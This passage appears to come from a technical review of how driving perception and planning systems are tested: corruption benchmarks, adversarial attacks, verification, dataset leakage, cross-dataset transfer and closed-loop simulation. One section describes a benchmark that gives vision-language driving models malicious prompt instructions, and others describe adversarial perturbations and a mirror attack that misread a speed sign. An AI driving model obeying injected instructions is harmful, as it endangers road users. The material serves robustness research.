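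Benchmark designers also choose the severity levels, and this choice affects the average score. MultiCorrupt's three fog levels correspond to visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres. Under the haze formula given earlier, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 61%, 37% and 5% of her contrast at these levels. The benchmark weights all three equally, so replacing the 50-metre level with a 100-metre one would raise the average without any change to the detector. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in practice, but their mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, presumably because nobody knows the frequencies.

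Scores also depend on which corruptions are used. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that corruptions designed for robustness tests generally lowered detection scores more than distortions designed for image-quality research. "Severity 3" therefore has no fixed meaning across benchmarks. Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle level of five because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They also report each model's score under its worst corruption, which at least prevents good results on brightness from offsetting bad ones on snow.

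An average over object classes can improve while the detector gets worse at finding people. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a training method that raised average precision under corruption in five of six combinations of detector and object class on the ONCE driving dataset. In the sixth, the PointRCNN detector's score for pedestrians fell from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100. The drop is small, but a score of 4 means the detector was almost useless for pedestrians before and after. Some results leave out pedestrians, such as the KITTI-C figures in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, which cover only cars of moderate difficulty.

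### Searching for a failure and proving there is none

An adversarial search looks for the most harmful change to the input within a set limit. In the usual version, the tester uses the model's weights to calculate how a tiny change to each brightness value would affect the loss. The search shifts all the values slightly in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats until the model fails or time runs out.

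*RESBev* (2026), which proposes a defence, also reports results for unprotected models that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. The score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and true maps. One of these models, BEVFormer, scored 46.70 on clean images. At three increasing severities, simulated snow reduced this to 32.85, 27.09 and 24.39, and an adversarial search called the C&W attack reduced it to 24.96, 17.54 and 10.18. Another model, LSS, scored lower under the heaviest snow (4.76) than under the strongest attack (6.51). Heavy snow changes an image far more than the attack does, since the attack searches for harmful changes within a small limit.

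Attackers can also change the physical scene instead of the image file. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys physical patterns that make detectors miss or misidentify objects. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labelled it as 80 km/h.

Let *r* be the distance from an image to the nearest altered version on which the model fails, measured as the largest change to any brightness value. If a search finds a failure with no brightness value changed by more than three levels, then 3 is an upper bound on *r*. If a proof also rules out every failure within half a level, then 0.5 is a lower bound, and *r* lies between 0.5 and 3.

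An unsuccessful search does not raise the lower bound, because a better search might succeed. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks often quickly defeat new defences against adversarial perturbations. An unsuccessful proof is also inconclusive, because the model may be robust even if the method was too crude to show it. For a safety claim, only the lower bound is a guarantee, and it covers only the stated images and changes.

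Formal verification is meant to provide such proofs. Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a switch that replaces negative results with zero. With every switch fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula that a verifier can check exactly. But a large detector can have millions of switches, and if just 100 of them could be on or off within the permitted changes to the input, there are up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

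Faster methods track only the range of values that each unit can take, so they lose information about how the units' values are related. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, two units each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2. Over dozens of layers, this overestimate can grow until the calculated range for the pedestrian score includes both a confident detection and no detection.

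A robustness proof must also cover more for a detector than for a classifier. It must show that a box still overlaps the pedestrian enough, that its confidence stays above the threshold, and that the step that removes duplicate boxes doesn't delete it.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer appears with probability *p*, the answer cannot change within a distance of

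*R* = *σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of all squared brightness changes. With heavy noise of *σ* = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and *p* = 99%, *R* is about 0.58. A distance of 0.58 could cover a large change to one pixel. Spread evenly over the 6.2 million values of a high-definition frame, it allows each value to change by about 0.06 of a level on the 0 to 255 scale, far below the limit of 2 levels used earlier. The tester can only estimate *p* by sampling, which requires many runs of the network for each frame and makes the guarantee statistical.

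### Tests without labels

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's outputs for two related images have the relation they should, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either image. For example, adding light rain to an image should leave the steering angle nearly the same, and mirroring an image of an empty lane should change the angle's sign. If the relation doesn't hold, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

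*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) mentions several tools that work this way. DeepTest transforms camera images and looks for faulty behaviour, DeepRoad redraws whole driving scenes with a generative network, and MarMot compares outputs for controlled variations of the input during the drive.

These methods let a team test on its entire archive of unlabelled recordings. Like other stability checks, they miss errors that stay the same when the input changes. The assumed relation between the original and changed outputs may also be wrong. A car should slow down in heavy snow, so a test that requires an unchanged speed would penalise correct driving. Mirroring a street scene also puts traffic on the wrong side of the road.

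Hendrycks and Dietterich use a similar check for short image sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the last. Their flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs for which the model's output changes. Suppose a detector follows one pedestrian through 31 frames and loses her twice, for one frame each time. It detects her in 94% of frames, but its output changes in four of the 30 pairs, or 13%.

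*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) is a recent dataset that suits this kind of test. Aher took ten clean video clips from drives in Michigan and applied 12 degradations at five severities, which gives 600 corrupted clips. Each lasts 128 frames, or about 4.3 seconds, and lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original. The degradations include fog, glare, water or dirt on the lens, and underexposure. The severities are unevenly spaced, at 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

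DRIVE-C has no bounding boxes, so the clips must be labelled before anyone can calculate recall or mAP. Aher reports no detector results. The baseline model predicts a "sensor health" score for each clip, and its predictions correlate only weakly with the reference values (0.339). They tracked underexposure well (0.77) but not sensor noise (−0.16). The reference values come from a formula that uses the severity setting, so their steady fall with severity is not independent evidence that the scale matches the effect on a detector. The dataset has only ten underlying scenes, so it is better for comparing degradations on the same street than for estimating how a model performs across streets.

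### Driving models that take written prompts

Some newer driving models use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and a written prompt and outputs a planned path as text. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for these models, built from nuScenes recordings. It has six corruptions of the sensor data and five of the prompt, such as altered characters, missing words or a malicious instruction. Each corruption covers 250 scenes and 5,689 frames. The benchmark measures the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds, and how often planned paths lead to a collision.

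Path error and collision rate can rise by very different amounts. Under motion blur, the average path error of UniAD, an end-to-end model without a language component, rose from 0.66 to 1.18 metres, while its collision rate rose ninefold, from 0.13% to 1.18%. The collision rate of DriveVLM, a language-based model that Liao and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, rose only from 0.29% to 0.38%. DriveVLM was more sensitive to changes in its prompt, where altered characters raised its path error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres.

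When Liao and colleagues tested their own model with malicious prompts and without its added defence, it produced no valid path in 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. Its collision rate still fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, because the average leaves out frames without a path. To correct for this, they divide the collision rate on corrupted inputs by the rate on clean inputs, then multiply by one plus the share of invalid outputs. The corrected figure is 101%, which suggests almost no loss of safety even though the model produced no valid path in about half the frames. Counting every missing path as a failure would be more informative.

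The recorded car never follows the planned path in these tests. A bad plan therefore has no effect on the next frame.

### Corrupting the sensors of a moving car

Lambertenghi and colleagues made the test closed-loop by altering live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. They collected 72 camera and lidar perturbations from earlier work and tested two driving systems. The first was an end-to-end network that steers from camera images. The second system uses geometry rather than a learned detector to group lidar points into objects, so its results are more relevant to the test method than to learned perception.

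They first ran both systems offline on perturbed versions of a 128-second recording and compared the outputs with those for the unaltered recording. On the road, they started each perturbation at its highest severity and lowered it after a failure. For the camera system, the rank correlation between offline steering error and failure on the road was 0.56. None of the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity offline was among the five worst on the road.

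Simulated raindrops on the lens caused eight times as much offline error as a filter that keeps edges and removes smooth shading. The car completed its route with the raindrops at full strength, but with the filter it collided near the end. The contrast was even sharper for the lidar system, which lost 26% of its detections offline when points were removed at random but still finished the route at the highest severity. With impulse noise, it lost less than 4% of its detections offline but failed the route at all three severities.

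Brief gaps in detection are a likely reason. In the lidar runs that succeeded, the system detected vehicles within five metres at least 94% of the time. But Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles disappear and reappear between successive frames, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. As in Pai's taxiing example, an average over single frames doesn't show whether misses are scattered or consecutive. Steering errors can also build up, because each one changes the position from which the camera takes the next image.

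Live testing limits the choice of corruptions because the simulation has to keep up with the sensors. The team allowed 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 per lidar scan. Their simulated camera fog took 288 milliseconds, and MultiCorrupt's lidar snow took about 36 seconds, so they used neither on the road. For lidar, they substituted simpler versions of fog, rain and snow.

The study used a single 450-metre street, which the camera network had also trained on. There were 119 road runs, about one per setting, so chance could have decided some individual results and changed which settings came out as the five worst. The lack of overlap is therefore weaker evidence than the moderate correlation across all settings.

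## How is perception tested on unfamiliar scenes?

A test of how perception generalises needs new recordings, unlike a corruption test, and the score depends on how much those recordings overlap with the training data. In several standard driving datasets, the overlap is far greater than users assumed, because the same streets appear in both the training and test sets.

### The same streets in training and test

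Assigning each whole drive to one set keeps near-copies of training images out of the test set, but a recording fleet passes the same junctions repeatedly, so a new drive can still show familiar kerbs, signs and buildings. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn about leakage through both repeated areas and near-identical frames, and give Cityscapes, which assigns each city to a single set, as an example of a clean split. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an automatic check that gives each image a short code, called a perceptual hash, which is similar for similar images. Matching codes across the two sets reveal possible leaks. This should work well for near-identical frames but is less likely to match a junction at noon with the same junction in the rain from another lane, so a team also needs to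 compare the positions of its recordings.

The best-documented case is online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from current sensor data, without a stored map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined the two datasets that most of these models train on. One, nuScenes, contains 1,000 drives from about five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. Its makers split it into training and evaluation sets by time. This is reasonable for detecting cars, which move, but the road layout stays the same, so a mapping model can be tested on roads it saw in training.

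Lilja and colleagues divided the cities into regions by hand, so that training and test streets were in separate areas but came from a similar mix of neighbourhoods. They then retrained existing models, including MapTRv2, the best camera-based model on nuScenes.

| | Original split | Geographic split |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes test samples within 5 m of a training sample | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| MapTRv2 on nuScenes (mAP) | 72.7 | 26.2 |
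| Argoverse 2 test samples within 5 m of a training sample | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| MapTRv2 on Argoverse 2 (mAP) | 65.3 | 55.2 |

For maps, mAP counts a predicted line as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true one (0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres). Holding out whole cities or districts lowered the scores again, to an average of 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, most of the drop had already come from testing on new streets in the same cities.

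Two other findings suggest that the models had memorised streets. A model trained on the original split drew a side road that no camera could see. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the geographic one, which tests on different streets from those used in training.

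The leak also affected design decisions. On the original split, training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task seemed to help, raising its score from 56.6 to 59.8. On the geographic split, the extra task made no significant difference.

### Comparing two models on the same scenes

A new split changes both the training and test streets, so part of any drop in performance could come from harder test streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) avoids this problem in a study of NAVSIM, a benchmark for end-to-end models. NAVSIM gives a model one moment from a recorded drive and scores its plan for the next four seconds out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene.

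Poh and colleagues trained each model once on the original split and once on a geographic split, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the geographic split, and a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive lost the most. Its score was 6.9 points lower in scenes where a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points lower in the other scenes.

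A camera-only model called LTF lost 3.8 points when Poh and colleagues scored each version on the shared test scenes. It seemed to lose only 0.3 points when they scored each version on its own test set, as is normal for a benchmark.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion about memorised places in *Driving on Memory*. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data of the DrivoR model, its score did not drop on a harder version of NAVSIM, which includes artificially re-rendered views. Poh and colleagues repeated the test on original recordings with DiffusionDrive and LTF, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. Both results can be right, because the studies used different models and images. The evidence of memorisation is strong for the original recordings, since DrivoR also lost 3.4 points in the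 shared-scene comparison. Nobody has yet shown whether the effect persists with re-rendered views.

Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues also casts doubt on NAVSIM as a test of perception. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same place, which can't show the current traffic. The model scored 91.1 with the stored features, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 without either. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model detects the vehicles and pedestrians around it.

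*MapLightning* (2026) argues that overlap between training and test locations should matter less for detecting moving objects than for mapping. It uses a geographic split for maps but the original nuScenes split for object detection. Results from Poh and colleagues for SparseDrive, which does both tasks, partly support this argument. Under a geographic split, its mapping score fell by 59%, from 55.1 to 22.3, and its detection score fell by 22%, from 41.8 to 32.8. The test scenes also changed, so memorised streets may not explain all of the detection loss, but a fall of that size is hard to dismiss.

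Papers still report results on the leaky original nuScenes split. *ReSMap* (2026) reports a mapping score of 84.9 on it, but warns that the split may overestimate generalisation. Claims of low overlap between training and test data need to state the distance used to measure it. The new split by Lilja and colleagues leaves about 1% of nuScenes test samples within 5 metres of training data, whereas *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) reports 11% within 30 metres for another regional split. The wider radius is the more cautious choice for a model that maps the road 30 metres ahead.

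### From Karlsruhe to California

A tougher test is to train a detector in one country and test it in another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, using lidar detectors and five public datasets, which they converted to a common format. Two of the datasets were KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, and Waymo's, recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. The study covered only cars and counted a detection as correct if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70%.

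The PointRCNN detector scored an average precision of 11.9 on nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's data when trained on KITTI, and 85.3 when trained on Waymo's own data. When Wang and colleagues ignored height and compared the predicted and actual boxes only from above, the scores were 45.2 and 90.1.

Some datasets are harder than others, so a model tested on unfamiliar data should be compared with one trained on that data. The detector trained on KITTI scored 82.5 on KITTI but 13.3 on nuScenes, a fall of 69.2 points. A detector trained on nuScenes itself reached only 38.1 there, perhaps because the nuScenes lidar has 32 beams and KITTI's has 64. About 44 points of the fall therefore reflect harder data, and the remaining 25 reflect the move to unfamiliar data. This comparison is imperfect, since a model trained on the target data may score poorly simply from having had few examples to learn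 from.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the failures were cars that the detector had detected but boxed badly. When they lowered the required overlap below 40%, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as one trained on KITTI. Each detector had learned the car sizes common where its training data was collected. Germany's best-selling car at the time was the Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long, while the American best-seller was a Ford pickup more than five metres long.

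Small errors in size add up. Suppose a car is 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the detector places a box of 4.4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres inside it. Seen from above, the box covers 79% of the car and counts as correct. In three dimensions it covers only 66%, so the benchmark counts the car as missed.

When Wang and colleagues gave each box from the KITTI detector the true size of the car, the detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1. As a practical correction, they resized the cars in KITTI's training scenes to match the average car size in Waymo and trained the detector further on these scenes, which raised the score to 53.3. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes gave 70.9.

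Predicting too short a box for a car is much less dangerous than missing the car, although the planner may leave too little room behind it. A cross-dataset score doesn't distinguish the two errors unless the tester also reports results at a looser overlap threshold.

### Cross-dataset tests in 2026

Camera detectors still perform much worse on datasets they were not trained on. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on video from a single front camera and tested them across four datasets. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, out of 100, on Waymo's data.

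| Detector | Trained on Waymo | Trained on nuScenes | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 38.0 | 13.1 | 34% |
| Sparse4D v3 | 38.9 | 9.5 | 24% |
| Far3D | 39.6 | 10.8 | 27% |
| BEVFormer v2 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 71% |
| MAGneT-3D | 39.3 | 17.2 | 44% |

BEVFormer v2 retains the largest share of its score only because it scored poorly even when trained on Waymo's own data. MAGneT-3D, which Kotb and colleagues designed for such transfers, scores highest among the detectors trained on nuScenes, but still less than half of what it scores when trained on Waymo. Kotb and colleagues also tested on ONCE, a Chinese dataset, but trained no detector on it, so their ONCE scores can't show how much of the loss comes from the change of dataset.

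Much of the camera problem is geometric, because a car's height in the image depends on both its distance and the camera's focal length. A car 1.5 metres tall that fills 50 pixels is about 38 metres away in a nuScenes front-camera image, but about 62 metres away in one from Waymo. A detector that has learned the nuScenes relation between height and distance will place Waymo's cars too close. When Kotb and colleagues removed the step that corrects for focal length, MAGneT-3D's average score on unfamiliar datasets fell from 18.6 to 14.8.

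A change in field of view causes another error. StreamPETR begins its search from a fixed set of positions learned in training, and for the nuScenes front camera these fall within a view of about 70 degrees. Objects in the ONCE images span 92 degrees, but StreamPETR's detections there span only 73, so it misses objects at both edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping in from the side would first appear.

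Lidar detectors have similar difficulties. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports a severe drop in performance when a detector trained on Argoverse 2 is tested on nuScenes, and attributes it to differences between the lidars. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) still treats learned car sizes as a core problem, and proposes predicting a car's nearest corner instead of its centre. *GBlobs* (2025) uses the local shape of the lidar points as input to the detector, and reports gains of more than 21 points from Waymo to KITTI and 12 from nuScenes to KITTI. The gain from Waymo to nuScenes was small because the method could not make up for the much sparser lidar data in nuScenes.

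A transfer can also be easy for one task and hard for another, so it makes little sense to describe one dataset as simply "far" from another. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) reports that, when the task is to label individual lidar points instead of drawing boxes, transfer is much better between Waymo and nuScenes than in pairings that include KITTI.

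### What caused the drop?

A cross-dataset score usually reflects several changes at once. In the KITTI detector's California test, the streets were new, the cars were larger and the lidar was different. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish a mismatch in the world, such as missing objects or weather, from one in the sensor data. Labelling rules can also differ, so a detector may lose points without making a mistake.

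According to *UniFlow* (2025), bicycle boxes include the rider in Waymo but not in nuScenes. If a bicycle is 1.1 metres high and the rider's head is at 1.8 metres, a perfect nuScenes box covers only 61% of a perfect Waymo box. Class names can also be misleading. *From Dataset to Real-world* (2025) reports that Waymo's "Vehicle" class includes buses and motorcycles, and splits it into five classes before comparing datasets. Kotb and colleagues instead merged all classes into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles.

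Simply merging datasets has often made models worse at detection and point labelling. *UniFlow* suggests that conflicting labels may be the reason, and offers some indirect evidence. It trains models to estimate how each lidar point moves, a task with no object classes, and combining three datasets improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Each suspected cause needs its own check.

| Suspected cause | Check |
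|---|---|
| Sensor | Record the same scenes with both set-ups |
| Object size | Replace predicted sizes with true ones and score again |
| Labelling rules | Relabel one dataset under the other's rules |
| Unfamiliar places or objects | Measure the loss that remains after the other three checks |

The sensor check is hard to do on real roads because two vehicles can't occupy the same place at once. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) does it in simulation with the CamShift dataset, which records every scene through two camera set-ups at the same moment. The traffic, weather and objects are identical, so any difference in score comes from the cameras.

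Only the last row of the table concerns unfamiliar scenes in the ordinary sense. A manufacturer that fits the same sensors to every car and labels all its data by the same rules would avoid much of the performance loss in the published comparisons. Its cars would still encounter new streets and new objects, and published scores are of little use in predicting how well they would handle them.

### Real night, rain, fog and snow

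Public datasets differ in weather as well as place, which makes comparisons between them even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues list rain and night-time driving in nuScenes and Waymo, but neither condition in KITTI or Lyft. If a detector trained on KITTI fails on a wet night in Phoenix, the cause could be the rain, the darkness or the size of the cars.

ACDC, a dataset that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2021, shows the same streets in good and bad conditions. Its 4,006 images are divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, and each comes with a picture of roughly the same view in normal conditions. The labels assign a class to every pixel. People label dark or foggy images unreliably, so the annotators could consult the clear picture, and a separate mask marks the areas where the class is unclear from the image taken in bad conditions alone.

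The pairs match less exactly than with simulated weather, since the traffic has changed between the two visits, but the weather is real. Comparing the model with one trained on local bad-weather images shows how much of a loss training could prevent. Suppose a detector trained in daylight finds 90% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night on the same streets, while one trained on night images finds 75% at night. Then half of the 30-point loss comes from unfamiliarity and could be recovered with suitable training data. The other half remains even with night-time training, perhaps because the camera records too little light.

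Weather can have a large effect even when the sensor and country stay the same. Abrecht and colleagues cite experiments in which a change of weather heavily impaired a network that estimates distance from images. Thick fog remains the hardest condition to test because it is rare. Shafiee and colleagues describe the lack of suitable recordings as the main obstacle to generalising to adverse conditions, and see synthetic fog as one way to make up for it.

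### Objects without a label

Cross-dataset tests largely leave out unfamiliar kinds of object, because the tester keeps only the classes that the datasets share. A detector therefore can't lose points for missing an object outside those classes, such as a sofa on the motorway.

A car may still respond safely when its perception model misclassifies an object outside the label set. Abrecht and colleagues expect that a detector trained before electric scooters became common would generally classify their riders as pedestrians, which is wrong but may still make the car slow down. They also describe an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the model mistakes it for another sign with the same meaning, the car still stops. The worst outcome is that the model treats the object as background.

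CODA, a 2022 dataset, tests perception on 1,500 scenes with unusual objects, drawn from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE and covering more than 30 categories. The main measure is recall, because it credits a detector for drawing a box around a sofa even if the detector has no class for sofas. Precision is less useful because a box around an unlabelled object would count as a false alarm. Standard detectors trained on driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%.

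Average recall is usually the mean over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, so a figure of 13% does not mean that the detectors overlooked 87% of the objects. A box that overlaps a sofa by 62% meets three of the ten requirements and gets 30% of the credit, even though it would be good enough to make a car brake. A detector can also raise its recall by covering the image with boxes, so benchmarks limit how many it may draw. A result is easier to interpret if it includes recall at the 50% requirement and the number of boxes allowed.

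The 2021 benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan works with pixels instead of boxes. In one part, methods must find the pixels that belong to any kind of object outside the usual street classes. In another, they must find obstacles on the road, whether familiar or not. A method gives every pixel a score for strangeness. The tester then sets the threshold low enough to flag 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects and measures the share of other pixels that are also flagged, called the false positive rate at 95% recall.

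A false positive rate that sounds low can still make a method useless in practice. If a tyre covers 5,000 pixels of a two-million-pixel image, a method with 95% recall flags 4,750 of them. With a false positive rate of 10%, it also flags 199,500 pixels of ordinary road, buildings and sky, so about 98% of the flagged area is wrong.

Counting pixels also favours large objects. If the test contains a trailer of 100,000 pixels and a brick of 4,000, a method can miss the brick and still find 96% of the unknown pixels. For this reason, SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects, and those scores are more relevant to a team concerned with small debris.

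### When nobody knows the pretraining data

All these tests depend on knowing what data the model was trained on. That knowledge was never quite complete, because most detectors start from a network already trained on general photographs. Kotb and colleagues compared five detectors, all pretrained on ImageNet. They rightly call their transfers "zero-shot" in the sense that the models had no training data from the target datasets.

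Open-vocabulary detectors stretch the assumption much further. They learn from images paired with text, and at test time the user types the names of the objects to find. The detector matches each region of the image against those names, so it can look for a sofa even if no driving dataset has a label for one. *AutoExpert* uses one of these detectors, Detic, as a zero-shot reference on nuScenes, meaning that Detic had no nuScenes training for the task. It may still have learned from thousands of pictures of cars and traffic cones elsewhere. Vision-language models often learn from even larger web collections whose contents their makers do not publish.

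Earlier exposure can affect a test result, but only some kinds are a fault in the test. If the model has learned what sofas look like from furniture catalogues, that knowledge is useful and will help on the road. The score is unreliable, however, if the model has seen the test images themselves, which is a real possibility for public benchmarks. CODA's images come from datasets that anyone can download, and the unusual objects in SegmentMeIfYouCan come partly from pictures on the web.

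The remaining kind of exposure is to the place itself, which is harder to exclude. Poh and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive gained 6.9 points from training on a different drive past the same spot, and roughly 7 from training on the test scene itself. Web collections contain many photographs of famous streets, so pictures of the Las Vegas Strip taken after a model's training ended might still not test it on an unfamiliar place. It is unknown whether general pretraining has the same effect, because the planners Poh and colleagues tested had trained directly on driving in the places concerned.

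The methods that exposed the earlier leaks don't work when the training data are secret. Outsiders can't compare perceptual hashes or map positions with data they can't inspect, and few teams could afford to retrain a large model without the Pittsburgh data. Outsiders also can't apply Schmidt and colleagues' data-based definition of a corner case if they don't know the observed distribution.

A private test set helps only for a while. Abrecht and colleagues note that it leaks information each time developers submit a model and see its score. Teams therefore need a steady supply of new recordings, preferably from quiet, rarely photographed streets where they have placed unusual objects themselves.

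A recording made after training ended is clearly unseen, but it is much harder to say whether a place or a kind of object is. If new recordings represent the roads and weather in which the car will drive, the error rate on them is a fair estimate of the car's error rate, whatever the model saw in pretraining. But if the model finds a sofa in those recordings, the tester can't tell whether it would also find an object that is missing from both the recordings and the web.

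## How do driving systems behave in unfamiliar situations?

A car that detects an unfamiliar object must still respond to it correctly, and perception scores don't measure the response. A planner can steer the car into an obstacle that the detector found, and a missed obstacle may do no harm if it lies outside the car's path. Researchers can stage unfamiliar situations in a simulator and follow each one to its end. Incidents on public roads are more realistic, but outsiders can't repeat them with one thing changed, and the published records seldom identify which component failed.

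### Routes in pairs

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA, the simulator that most closed-loop driving research uses. CARLA benchmarks usually test a model on the same kinds of scenario it trained on, with the same small set of vehicles and props, so it can score well by repeating what it memorised.

Fail2Drive consists of 200 routes, averaging 219 metres in length, across a simulated area of 100 square kilometres. Half the routes contain standard CARLA situations. Each of the other 100 repeats one of these routes with the same road layout, starting positions and traffic goals, but adds one targeted change from one of 17 new scenario classes. In one class, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian.

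As in a corruption test, the pairing in Fail2Drive separates the effect of a change from the effects of location and traffic. But many of the changes require the driving system to act differently, so the pairs mostly measure generalisation to a shifted distribution.

Each model gets two scores. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route that the car completes, reduced for every infraction such as a collision. The success rate is the share of routes that it finishes without an infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

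combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

On the altered routes, a model called TransFuser++ had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1%, which gives a combined score of 67.5. This is 16.5% lower than its combined score of 80.8 on the familiar routes.

### Where the scores fell

The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative drop |
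|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average relative drop is 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Orion has the smallest drop, but it failed on nearly half of the familiar routes, so its score had less room to fall. The comparison can be meaningless for weak models. For example, UniAD's combined score for steering round obstacles rose by 84% on the altered routes, from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

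Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their closer analysis to the four models with combined scores above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. How far scores fell on an altered route depended heavily on what the route required.

| What the altered route requires | Example | Average drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | stopping and waiting at a blocked road | 53.6% |
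| Steering round altered obstacles | passing a construction site that lacks its usual sign | 33.6% |
| Braking for altered objects | yielding to an animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Ignoring irrelevant objects | driving past a construction site beside the road | 4.4% |

The 53.6% drop overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In three of the four classes that require new behaviour, the familiar route is an open road with nothing to react to, so the drop also reflects the difficulty of the situation itself, which might lower the score even of a model trained on blocked roads. Comparing animals with pedestrians isolates the effect of unfamiliarity better, because the car has to brake on both routes.

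The small drop in the last row is weak evidence that the models handle unfamiliar situations well. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed that the models usually kept following the lane when a situation was new to them. This is correct when the construction site is beside the road, so a model that never reacted to anything would pass these tests, even though it would also drive into a blocked road.

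Fail2Drive uses "robustness" for the routes with irrelevant objects. As in a corruption test, the right action is the same on both routes of each pair, but a construction site changes the image far more than sensor noise does. The class in which stickers or snow partly cover a stop sign is closer to a corruption test. Three of the four models were unaffected, while SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% of runs to 33%. SimLingo still detected the signs but stopped too far short of the line, which CARLA penalises. The score counts this cautious error as a failure, although it is much less dangerous than driving through the junction.

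### The blocked road, the printed road and the missing sign

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds. The car should stop and wait, but the training scenarios contained only obstacles that a car could drive around. TransFuser++ performed best of the four models and still lost 26.7% of its combined score. In one run it predicted a correct bounding box for the vehicle in its path, but planned to continue at full speed and hit it.

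A more extreme version puts a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and even identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ did not react to the wall either, although the photograph doesn't affect its lidar. The photograph can't fully explain the failures, because a combined score of zero means that no run succeeded, even at the fifth wall, which was plain brick.

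In the third example, the testers removed objects from CARLA's standard construction site, which has a large warning sign and a row of cones and forces the car to change lanes. Without the sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33.15 to zero, although the site still blocked the lane. SimLingo's fell from 75.74 to 56.12. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, and its score fell from 100 to zero when the testers removed them and left the sign.

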